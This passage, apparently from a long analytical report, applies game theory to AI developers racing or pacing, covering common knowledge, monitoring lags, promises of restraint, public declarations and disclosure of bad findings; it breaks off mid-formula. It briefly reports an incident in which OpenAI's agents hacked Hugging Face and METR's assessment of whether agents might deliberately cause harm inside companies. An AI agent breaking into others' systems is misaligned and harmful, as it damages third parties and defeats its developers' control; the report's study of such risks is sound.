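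Two letters can achieve what twenty confirmed messages could not, because common belief depends on how likely the doubts are at each level, and both developers expect the letters to arrive. In Rubinstein's game, however many messages arrive, the danger never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 9/19, or about 47 percent, because at every stage somebody thinks it more likely than not that the last message got lost. Both developers also have to know that the tester writes to both. In the children's version of the muddy-face puzzle, as Halpern and Moses point out, a father who secretly took each child aside would achieve nothing.

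The required *p* depends on *r*. If the developers are sure of the danger and doubt only whether the other has heard of it, *p* must reach the trust threshold. With *k* = 1/2, that threshold is two thirds at *r* = 1.2, as before, but 82 percent at *r* = 1.1. If they also doubt the danger itself, *p* must be higher. In the worst case, whenever A's belief is mistaken, the state is safe and B is racing. At *r* = 1.2, A then loses 0.8 by restraining when the belief is mistaken and gains 0.2 when it is correct, so *p* must be at least 80 percent.

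Morris and Shin (1996) write in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that common knowledge is necessary for *perfect* coordination. With the tester's letters, coordination is good but imperfect. In the dangerous state, there is an 18 percent chance that exactly one letter arrives, in which case one developer holds back while the other races. The generals would refuse this risk, but a developer might accept it because the alternative is a race in which it would lose 0.8.

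### Lederman's doubts

Lederman has a better objection than the one about infinitely many thoughts. He imagines a game show in which two contestants, Roman and Columba, look at a toy sailboat. If its mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is too short, pays $100. The mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems obvious that both should press.

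But things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows, it looks a little shorter to Columba. If it did, then for all she would know, it looks a little shorter again to him. After enough steps, the chain reaches a mast no taller than 100 cm, so the contestants don't have common knowledge that it's taller than that. Lederman applies the same argument to spoken announcements, varying their volume and pitch, and concludes that it isn't common knowledge that anybody said any words. If he is right, even a tester who reads out a result to A and B in the same room doesn't give them common knowledge of it.

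Lederman grants that the argument doesn't prove that people never have common knowledge, because it needs demanding assumptions about what is public between them. He also argues against common *p*-belief. He says the theorems that make it useful assume that the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs and each other's rationality. Anyone who allows that much common certainty, he argues, must also allow the similar assumptions that the sailboat argument needs to work against common *p*-belief.

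Lederman's argument seems partly right. His sailboat example is very close to a global game, with the height of the mast in place of *r*. Small private errors about a quantity can destroy common *p*-belief, which is why both developers race when *r* is between 1 and 4/3. But a warning read aloud in a room differs from a height, because people rarely hear something halfway between a warning and silence. Lederman's chain of reasoning has to pass through such cases, and since they almost never occur, A can be nearly certain that B heard the warning, and nearly certain that B is nearly certain. His point about the payoffs is harder to answer, because the figure of two thirds does assume that each developer knows what the other stands to gain and lose.

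He also denies that people need common knowledge to coordinate, and it does seem clear that Roman and Columba should press their buttons. But they need very little trust in each other to do so. A contestant who is sure about the mast should press if the other has even a 9 percent chance of pressing, since the contestant could win $1,000 and lose only $100. In the developers' terms, the contestants are well above the 4/3 cutoff, where private evidence is enough. The example is less relevant to two developers at *r* = 1.2, who need two-thirds confidence.

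Rubinstein's game is a harder case for Lederman, because there the players do need common knowledge. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) analyzes a version with the same loss rate and the same threshold of two thirds. Lederman calls the conclusion that the players never take the risk "bizarre", and points out that many people in experiments do take it after a few messages. He attributes the conclusion to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. Without that assumption, the generals in his version can rationally attack if each thinks the other might be a fanatic who attacks no matter what, or might suspect him of being one.

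In the developers' version, the corresponding fanatic is a company that stops as soon as it finds a danger, whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose B assigns probability *z* to A being such a company, and an ordinary A restrains itself once it has received a confirmation. After a single warning, B then assigns probability *z* + (1 − *z*) × 9/19 to A restraining itself. This reaches two thirds when *z* is 11/30, about 37 percent. At that point B restrains itself after one warning, an ordinary A does so after one confirmation, and racing stops spreading.

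So Rubinstein's result is fragile, and a reputation for stopping unilaterally could be worth more than any number of confirmed warnings. Other doubts about a rival have the opposite effect. If A thinks there is more than a one-third chance that B is a company that races no matter what, A will race at *r* = 1.2 even after a public announcement.

Lederman suggests that people coordinate by predicting each other from experience rather than by relying on common knowledge. Pedestrians expect strangers to step aside because strangers usually have. This may well be how most coordination works, but it's not encouraging for AI developers, who have mostly seen each other push ahead. They would need some reason to think the next decision will be different.

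### What a public signal adds

A public announcement could provide such a reason. Suppose a tester tells A and B together that *r* is 1.2, and it is common knowledge that the tester is never wrong by more than 0.1. The developers still have slightly different readings, but the chain of doubts that led down to 0.98 now stops at 1.1, where the game is still a stag hunt. Neither developer has to worry that its rival thinks racing is best whatever happens, or that its rival has the same worry about it, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium again.

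The announcement doesn't rule out a race. Mutual racing was the only equilibrium when the evidence was private, and it is one of two after the announcement. Which one occurs depends on what the developers expect each other to do. Whether they could improve those expectations by declaring their intentions is a separate question.

Above 4/3, the same change works in the other direction. If *r* is about 1.5 and each developer has only private evidence, both restrain, because the possibility that *r* is above 2 supports restraint down to the cutoff. If the tester announces that *r* is 1.5, give or take 0.1, it becomes common knowledge that *r* is below 2, and mutual racing is an equilibrium again. Restraint is still the better equilibrium, and the less risky one for a developer that is unsure of its rival. But two developers that had always raced might keep racing after the announcement, when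 they would have stopped without it.

Real public evidence has no guaranteed limit on its errors, so the outcome depends on how precise it is compared with the private evidence. In 2002 the economist Christian Hellwig showed that, as both kinds of evidence become more precise, several equilibria return if the variance of the public signal shrinks faster than the standard deviation of the private ones. This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because when errors are small, their variance is much smaller than their standard deviation.

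In the two-developer game with *k* = 1/2, even a fairly imprecise public report can leave two equilibria. Suppose the developers start with no idea of *r*. Their private readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a public report with a standard deviation of 0.04 puts *r* at 4/3. In one equilibrium, each developer restrains if its own reading is above about 1.04. In another, each restrains only if its reading is above about 2.04. A developer with a reading of 1.2 therefore restrains in the first and races in the second. It pays attention to the report, although its own reading is far more accurate, because its rival has seen the same report.

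## Is shared knowledge of the danger enough if rivals cannot see each other's work?

Telling two rivals about an alarming test result together shows each what the other knows, but not what the other does afterward. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both remarks and ask why coordination is so hard. They returned to the question in September 2026 with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In both papers, the firms know exactly how dangerous their work is, so if they race, ignorance of the danger is not the reason.

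### A race against safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of AI safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold, but while either is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on how far the leading firm is above the threshold. A second firm at the same level therefore adds no risk, as when *k* is 0 in the two-developer game.

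Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *x* and a rival with capability *y* earns profits at the rate

e^(α*x* − β*y*)

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit if they advance together.

The safe course is *pacing*, which means advancing at speed *g*, exactly as fast as the threshold rises. Whether the firms will do this depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it actually is. Theorem 1 compares this number with two cutoffs, for firms that base their choices only on the current capabilities and the threshold:

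| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in all circumstances is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard costs less than that, both firms prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the growth, (1 − *g*)α, that a leading firm gives up if it slows down alone, while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits as before. The cutoffs differ by (1 − *g*)β, so the middle range exists only because the firms take profits from each other.

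Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For firms that start level at the threshold, a permanent race is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or about 0.345, per unit of current profit, while permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Both firms know that they both prefer pacing.

Suppose one firm starts at the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it slows to the safe speed while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. But if the rival also slows to the safe speed once it has caught up, the leader earns about 0.370. Between these two plans, the leader should slow down only if it thinks there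 is at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

Common knowledge of the danger doesn't determine which of these happens, even though the firms at this stage of the model also see each other's capability at every moment. The middle range resembles the stag hunt in this respect, and the upper cutoff corresponds to 1/*k* in the two-developer game.

Pacing also becomes harder the longer the firms have been racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two firms with equal capabilities will pause to let safety catch up only if they are no more than about 0.06 past the threshold. Beyond that, both prefer to keep racing because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain. Racing firms cover this distance in about an eighth of a unit of time. If today's models are already well past what safety research can handle, a pacing equilibrium at the threshold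 offers little reassurance.

Faster safety research would help. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff to 0.8, so at a constant hazard of 0.9, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is also easier to sustain in this model when firms are more patient or the hazard is greater.

### When rivals see only released models

AI companies develop and use models internally before they release them. To capture this, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed lag *L*, when the rival deploys its new model. Profits and danger also begin only at deployment.

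Suppose both firms promise to pace as long as everything they see is consistent with pacing, and to race forever otherwise. A firm that breaks the promise can race in secret for a time *L*. By the time its rival notices, the firm has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never close because both are now at full speed. The threat of a race deters cheating only if this lead is small enough.

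In Proposition 4 of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whether pacing can survive a lag depends on the effective hazard. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, because either firm does better by racing however the other responds. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would rather pace even if its rival would never detect its cheating. If it is between the cutoffs and the hazard also has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. The next table applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard, with α, β, *g* and the discount rate as before.

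| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last | Lead built in secret during that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None; pacing fails | |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | Any | |

With a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats has profits 84 percent above the pacing level by the time its rival's response reaches the market, if no disaster has happened. A longer lag would make cheating worthwhile.

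Fudenberg and Koh don't fit the model to real companies, so 0.61 can't be converted into months. The model is more useful for showing that firms need the closest view of each other when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. If better evidence convinced both firms that the hazard was 0.9 rather than 0.6, they could tolerate a lag nearly seven times as long. Shared knowledge of the danger can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee pacing, though, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

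AI agents can do damage while a company is still testing them or using them internally, so the assumption that a model is harmless until its release is doubtful. A firm that races in secret may therefore face the danger before it earns the profits, which should make cheating less attractive. But its rival may also be exposed to a danger it can't see.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin* examines how quickly firms need to learn that a rival has stopped. In this setting, both firms advance at full speed until they stop for good, and the danger lasts only while either firm is advancing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, then in every equilibrium the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen at its current level.

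The two-developer game shows why, if A can move first. Suppose *r* is 1.2, *k* is 1/2, and A stops in full view of B and cannot start again. B then gets 0 by restraining and −0.2 by racing, so it restrains. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to fear stopping first. With the same information about the danger, the game had two equilibria when the developers chose simultaneously, but now only mutual restraint remains. At *r* = 0.8, stopping first would not lead B to restrain, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma and B would gain 0.2 by racing after A had stopped.

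Seeing rivals' work helps less in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because firms in its model can speed up again at any time. In the July 2026 version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their argument depends on stops being permanent. If firms could resume, the threat of resuming might lead them to stop earlier or race longer. A real AI company that paused would probably keep its staff, chips and models, so its rivals would also have to watch for a restart.

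Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the rival finds out, the firm that stopped falls behind and the danger continues. If the unit of time in their numerical example is a year, stopping together is worth 10 times the current yearly profit, racing forever about 1.2 times, and stopping against a rival that never notices about 0.7 times. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average, but if it takes less, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each still prefers to stop second, so they tend to go too far, but less so when the news travels faster.

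Fifteen years is an undemanding standard, since racing in the example would bring disaster after one year on average. The standard is lax because the firms have so much to gain from stopping together.

The standard gets stricter if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Suppose the two firms agree to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. The sooner that proof arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting for it, so faster monitoring makes a joint stop harder to sustain. But it also makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival will find out sooner and follow.

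At some levels of trust, faster news does harm before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. With the same numbers as before, if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, rational firms can stop together, although they may also race. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, they race forever in every equilibrium, because firms lose too little by waiting for proof and stopping first is still too risky. If it takes less time than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

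In this example, faster news does such harm only when a firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below about 5 percent, both firms race even if each would instantly see the other stop. If the chance is 50 percent and news takes half a year on average to arrive, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is below 1 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs, but the example suggests that faster monitoring is more likely to help than to hurt unless the firms deeply distrust each other.

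In the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider a different change to the model that matters more for warnings about AI: the danger persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping then keeps the danger from growing further but does not remove it. If the danger turns out to be higher by the same amount at every level of technology, the firms race for longer, because they have less of a future to protect.

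Both papers assume the firms have no doubt about the hazard itself, so they don't cover what happens when A and B interpret a warning differently. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also models only two firms and assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. In reality, a company might speed up that research by spending some of its profits on it, or slow it down by moving safety researchers to other work. The result about immediately visible stops does extend to more than two firms. In both models, the firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find restraint easier.

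### What can rivals see in 2026?

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outsider who tracks a company's internal research, could shorten or remove the monitoring lag. They name METR, which tests advanced AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text they generate before answering.

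The evaluators saw much more than a rival can. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used, though METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment ended on 16 March and the public report appeared on 19 May, so its readers were about nine weeks behind. The public report dealt with whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies, so a rival could learn from it how well the four companies controlled their agents, but not whether any of them had slowed down.

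An outside tester spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Someone inside a company may notice things that it would leave out of its documents. But a three-week visit cannot assure rivals about what the company does after the tester leaves, and an agreement to pace development requires that assurance for as long as it lasts.

Other assessments give rivals a narrower view. METR's *Featured Research* lists a May 2026 review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and development. Rivals can learn from the review whether an outsider accepts Anthropic's account of how much AI is speeding up its research. This bears more directly on pace than tests of agents' behaviour do. The list also includes an August investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Rivals can learn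 from such an investigation what went wrong at a company, but only after the event.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on companies for access and computing credits. A company that wanted to race could stop cooperating. If the evaluator worked inside the company permanently, rivals would notice its removal and could treat that as a broken promise without waiting for the next model.

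An evaluator would also need to know what to check. Amodei's September 2026 essay and an open letter both call for pacing the frontier, but the think tank IFP finds the term vague enough to cover many different policies. In the model, pacing means matching the speed of safety research, which everyone can see. In practice, there is no agreed measure of that speed. Companies could agree to limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in each training run, and have the evaluator promptly tell all of them whether anyone had exceeded the limit. A could then learn that B was keeping to the agreement without learning how B builds its models.

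## Do joint declarations and consensus reports make AI risk common knowledge?

Joint declarations have made it common knowledge among AI developers that many experts and company leaders say they are worried. They have not made it common knowledge how large the danger is or who would hold back if others did. A developer in a stag hunt most needs to know those two things, and a signature on an open letter may not reveal them even if every rival reads it.

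### What makes a statement public?

In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Chwe (2001) studies how ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts let audience members learn what the others know. He imagines two colleagues who get separated on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement yells to them to get off and join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. One hears the yell and sees the other look up, but he stays on the bus because he can't tell whether the other saw that he had heard it too.

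Many customs make sense as solutions to this problem. People who sit in a circle facing inward can see whether everyone is paying attention. In a group dance, anyone who stopped paying attention would spoil the pattern. Advertisers pay more per viewer to appear on popular television programmes, and Chwe's explanation is that viewers of these programmes know that many others are watching.

Whether a declaration on AI creates common knowledge therefore depends first on whether the parties that matter were there and could see each other there. Publishing the text widely is a poor substitute. Chwe notes that news travels slowly through a close-knit group, where a person's friends mostly know each other, but that such a group is better at producing common knowledge. Researchers who move between neighbouring American companies may therefore have a good idea of what their rivals thought of an open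 letter, but much less idea of what Chinese developers thought.

It also matters whether the claim is specific enough to imply an action. Chwe points out that common knowledge depends on shared symbols, because each listener has to know how the others understood the message. Suppose A and B both sign a statement that racing is seriously dangerous. In the two-developer game with *k* = 1/2, A might mean that *r* is 0.8, in which case it should still race whatever B does. B might mean 1.2, and would restrain if it trusted A, or 2.5, and would restrain anyway. The statement's wording is then common knowledge, but neither developer knows whether the other will race.

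Finally, would a party that didn't believe the statement have signed it? If so, its signature says little about its beliefs.

### Is a promise of restraint worth anything?

Aumann raised a related problem in 1990 about promises in a stag hunt. A player who intends to make the safe choice still does better if the other makes the risky choice of cooperating, so players will promise to cooperate whether or not they intend to. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

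The two-developer game bears this out. At *r* = 1.2 and *k* = 1/2, A's payoffs are:

| | If B restrains | If B races | What A gains from B's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| **A races** | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

A wants B to hold back whether or not A does, so A would promise restraint either way. In general, a racer gains *kr* from its rival's restraint. Aumann's objection disappears when *k* is 0, because a racer then suffers the same damage whether or not its rival races too, and has nothing to gain by lying. The objection probably still applies to real companies, because a racer would usually rather have the market to itself, a motive that the two-developer game leaves out.

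Still, if B believes A's promise and holds back, A does better by keeping it (0 against −0.2), whereas in a prisoner's dilemma A would do better by breaking it. According to Charness, the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk will work in a stag hunt anyway.

Charness had students in Barcelona play stag hunts in which one player in each pair could first send a written note of intent. Nearly all the senders promised to cooperate, and both players cooperated in 86 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 21 percent when nobody could send a note. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders made the same promise, but both players cooperated in only two of 90 pairs.

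Other results are closer to Aumann's prediction. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared a game in which a player who breaks a promise gains from the other's cooperation with one in which that player gets the same payoff whether or not the other cooperates. According to Charness, players who had both promised to cooperate did so 50 percent of the time in the first game and 96 percent in the second. The first game corresponds roughly to a positive *k* and the second to a *k* of 0.

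Farrell suggested that it matters whether the sender writes the message before or after choosing an action. When Charness made senders choose first, their messages were much less effective. An AI company that promises restraint after ordering the chips for its next model resembles these senders.

### When a few committed racers frighten everyone

Aumann's players know each other's payoffs, but real rivals often don't. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two countries that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each country knows its own cost of arming, but only how likely the other's possible costs are. Nearly every possible government would prefer that neither country armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few would arm whatever the other did.

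Their game has the same payoffs as a version of the two-developer game in which developers differ in how much they gain from racing and each knows only its own gain. Suppose one racer lowers each developer's payoff by 1.2, a second lowers it by less than 0.01 more, and a developer's gain is equally likely to be anything from about 0.21 to 1.21. A developer that gains more than 1.2 will race whatever its rival does, but the chance of such a gain is less than 1 percent.

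A developer that gains slightly less than 1.2 would hold back if it were sure its rival would too, but a 1 percent chance of facing a committed racer is enough to make it race. Once such developers race, the chance of meeting a racer rises to about 2 percent, which is enough to make developers with slightly smaller gains race too. That raises the chance to 3.4 percent, and the process continues until every developer races, although nearly all would have preferred mutual restraint.

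Baliga and Sjöström give the condition for fear to spread this far. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a country's cost of arming is at most *c*, and let *d* be what an unarmed country loses if the other arms. However rare the committed types are, everyone arms if

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*

This holds when costs are spread evenly, as gains are in the example. It fails if low-cost countries are rare enough, because a moderate-cost country would then be unlikely to meet one. The spread of fear also requires doubt on both sides. If everyone were certain that one developer would rather stop than race, fear could not begin to spread.

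Now let both developers make a public announcement before they choose. The obvious arrangement, in which eager developers admit that they will race and the rest promise restraint, doesn't work, because the eager ones would rather lie. Baliga and Sjöström find a stranger one that does. In the example, it divides developers into three groups:

| Share of developers | Gain from racing | What they announce | If both promise restraint |
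|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Lowest | Restraint | They restrain |
| 5% | In between | Racing | (They never promise it) |
| 15% | Highest | Restraint | They race |

If both developers announce that they will race, both hold back, because each has shown that it isn't a committed racer. If the announcements differ, both race. Developers in the middle group are willing to announce that they will race because they care most about matching their rival's action, and the announcement guarantees that they will match it.

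Both developers always race if they don't talk, but when they do, both hold back 64 percent of the time. In another 24 percent, one developer keeps its promise and the other breaks it, and in the remaining 12 percent both race. After they exchange promises, each can be 84 percent sure that the other intends to keep its promise.

The chance of a race falls towards zero as the advantage of having better weapons than the rival and the share of committed types shrink together. In the two-developer game, that advantage is the damage a second racer adds, which also tempts a racer to lie. This pattern of announcements would break down if *k* in the example rose to about 0.07 and the share of committed racers rose with it to about 8 percent. Even where the pattern can work, the two sides might ignore each other's announcements and both race.

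Baliga and Sjöström show that the broken promises are unavoidable, because in any equilibrium where talk prevents some races, committed types sometimes take advantage of peaceful ones. Their example is the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Hitler had no intention of respecting it, but Britain thought trusting him was a chance worth taking. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the 1963 test ban treaty.

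### When the doubt is about the danger

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side is unsure only of the other's motives. In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) study countries that each get a slightly inaccurate private reading of whether they are playing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. As in the global games discussed earlier, neither country ever cooperates if mutual defection is the less risky outcome, no matter how accurate the readings are.

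Then they let the countries talk, which doesn't help in the cases they study. In a version like Rubinstein's electronic mail game, no exchange of messages changes the outcome. When readings vary smoothly, letting one country send a message from any finite list doesn't change the outcome either. Letting each country send one of two messages also doesn't help if a country would lose little enough by betraying a partner that cooperates.

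With *k* = 1/2, the payoffs of the two-developer game meet Acharya and Ramsay's condition for one-sided talk to achieve nothing whenever *r* is between 1 and 4/3. Their proof that two-sided talk fails covers only values of *r* up to about 1.07. At *r* = 1.2, a single company's declaration would therefore achieve nothing in their model, but an exchange of declarations might. They acknowledge that they have no general result. They assume that a country that defects still benefits from the other's cooperation, and show that talk can sometimes work without this assumption.

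The two models suggest different uses for a statement. If A trusts the evidence of danger but is unsure how much B wants to race, an exchange of promises might reassure A. If both are unsure how dangerous AI is, A has reason to doubt a warning from B, because B would like A to slow down whether or not AI is dangerous. An independent scientific panel wouldn't gain from A's restraint as a competitor would, so its findings might persuade both.

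### Declarations about AI since 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of scientists also signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Each company head could see the other two names, so each knew that the other two had considered the danger. But the statement didn't estimate the risk or commit the companies to any action, so a company that intended to race could have signed it.

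The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 did much the same for governments. At a meeting in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Because the delegates met in person, the declaration was closer to Chwe's inward-facing circle than a list of signatures on a website is. It became common knowledge that rival powers would say in public that the risks existed. The signatories promised to work together to understand the risks, but they set no limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

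The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, grew out of that meeting. Bengio chairs the large international group of experts who write the report. They review evidence rather than make promises, so Aumann's objection doesn't apply to them in the same way. A government official in one country can expect counterparts elsewhere to know of the report. But the experts leave policy to governments, so a government could accept everything in the report and still speed up AI development.

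A consensus report can also make disagreement public. Its writers may choose wording that the least worried of them can accept, or they may record that experts differ. Suppose A has concluded that *r* is 1.2 and assumes that B agrees. Both then read that 40 percent of experts put *r* below 1, where racing is best whatever the rival does. If A thinks B's managers are as likely as the experts to hold that view, it can put the chance that B holds back at no more than 60 percent, which is below the two thirds A needs to hold back itself. A now races even though its own estimate of *r* hasn't changed, and it might have been better off not knowing how divided the experts were.

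More recent statements address what to do about the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Any developer can see from the letter that the idea has wide scientific support. Developers can also see that the signatories think the tools still need work, which a company that doesn't want to slow down could use as a reason to wait.

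Two months later, after a summer of accidents involving AI agents, Amodei himself argued in an essay for pacing AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Their public replies showed everyone, including each other, that they knew what the essay proposed, which a list of signatures may not do. It is now close to common knowledge among the four that each has spoken in favour of slowing down.

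It is much less clear what each of them would do. All four sent the conciliatory message, but in Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium both sincere and insincere developers would send it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. If the critics are right, the head of a leading company might favour some kinds of pacing without being very worried about a catastrophe.

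As part of the exchange, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. A company that planned to race in secret would find evaluators inconvenient, so this commitment is better evidence of a company's intentions than an endorsement is. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that signals of this kind, which have a downside for the sender, would often work where signals without one fail. But hosting evaluators doesn't commit a company to slowing down.

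Also in September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and others. Co-authors usually read the same drafts, and each knows that the others have approved the text. Pachocki and Clark, who work at rival companies, can therefore each be confident of what the other has endorsed. But neither man can bind his company by signing a paper, and the colleagues who decide how fast to train the next model may disagree with him.

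Grace imagines that a pause might begin with a private conversation between Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, which would have some advantages over an open letter. The four could exchange their own estimates of the danger and agree on a date and a limit, and all of it would be common knowledge among them without being public. Aumann's objection would still apply to their promises unless evaluators could check them.

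Such a conversation would leave out China's developers and government. The US–China dialogue on AI that began in 2026 could include them. If the two delegations compared test results or proposed limits, each would know what the other had heard, even if the public did not. Merely repeating that AI carries serious risks would add little to what both countries declared at Bletchley in 2023.

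## Do public accidents achieve what internal evidence cannot?

Rivals can discount an accident less easily than a declaration, because the people who signed the declaration chose what to say. If one company's AI breaks into somebody else's systems and the news gets out, each rival hears about it and can assume that the others have too. A visible AI accident short of catastrophe is a *warning shot* if people take it as evidence of greater danger. More often, a developer learns of danger from its own tests and logs. These may reveal *misalignment*, where a model departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer gave it.

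| | Public accident | Finding inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it? | Victims, rivals, governments and the public | Some of the developer's staff |
| Do rivals see each other seeing it? | Usually, if it makes the news | No |
| Can a developer fake or withhold it? | Hard to fake, and hard to withhold once a victim notices | Easy to withhold, and outsiders can rarely tell if the developer exaggerates |
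| How well does it bear on catastrophe? | It shows whatever happened to go wrong | Tests can look for the most dangerous failings |
| How late does it arrive? | After the harm, sometimes by months | Possibly before the model's release |

In the two-developer game with *k* = 1/2, A and B both race if they both put *r* at 0.8. If a public accident raises both estimates to 1.2, and each can see that it has, they are in a stag hunt and may both hold back. If A instead finds the same evidence in its own logs and keeps it secret, B still puts *r* at 0.8 and races. A then gets −0.8 by racing and −1.2 by holding back, so it races. A would hold back alone only if its estimate of *r* were above 2.

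### Why findings stay private

A developer has several reasons to keep a bad finding to itself. An account of how a model misbehaved may reveal what the model can do and so help rivals and attackers. It may also bring legal trouble. When OpenAI published its technical report on a break-in by its agents in August 2026, Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents.

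Outsiders also have trouble checking a finding, because the evidence is in the developer's models, logs and training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse how they were trained. Without such access, B can't rule out that A is exaggerating.

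A well-known argument in economics suggests that secrecy shouldn't last. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know how good their product is and can stay silent about it but can't lie. To apply the argument to AI, suppose every developer runs a test that scores its model's danger from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and wants the public to think its score is low. If they all kept quiet, people would guess 50, so any developer with a score below 50 would gain by publishing it. Silence would then suggest a score between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so developers with scores below 75 would publish too. This *unravelling* continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

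Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the unravelling stops early if silence may mean there was nothing to report. Suppose only three quarters of developers have a score, and nobody outside can tell which ones. Developers with scores below about 67 now publish and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no score, so people's best guess for them is 50. The other half have scores above 67, which average 83. People therefore guess about 67 for any silent developer, so a developer with a score of 95 is better off staying silent.

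In general, if a share *p* of developers have a score, the cutoff is

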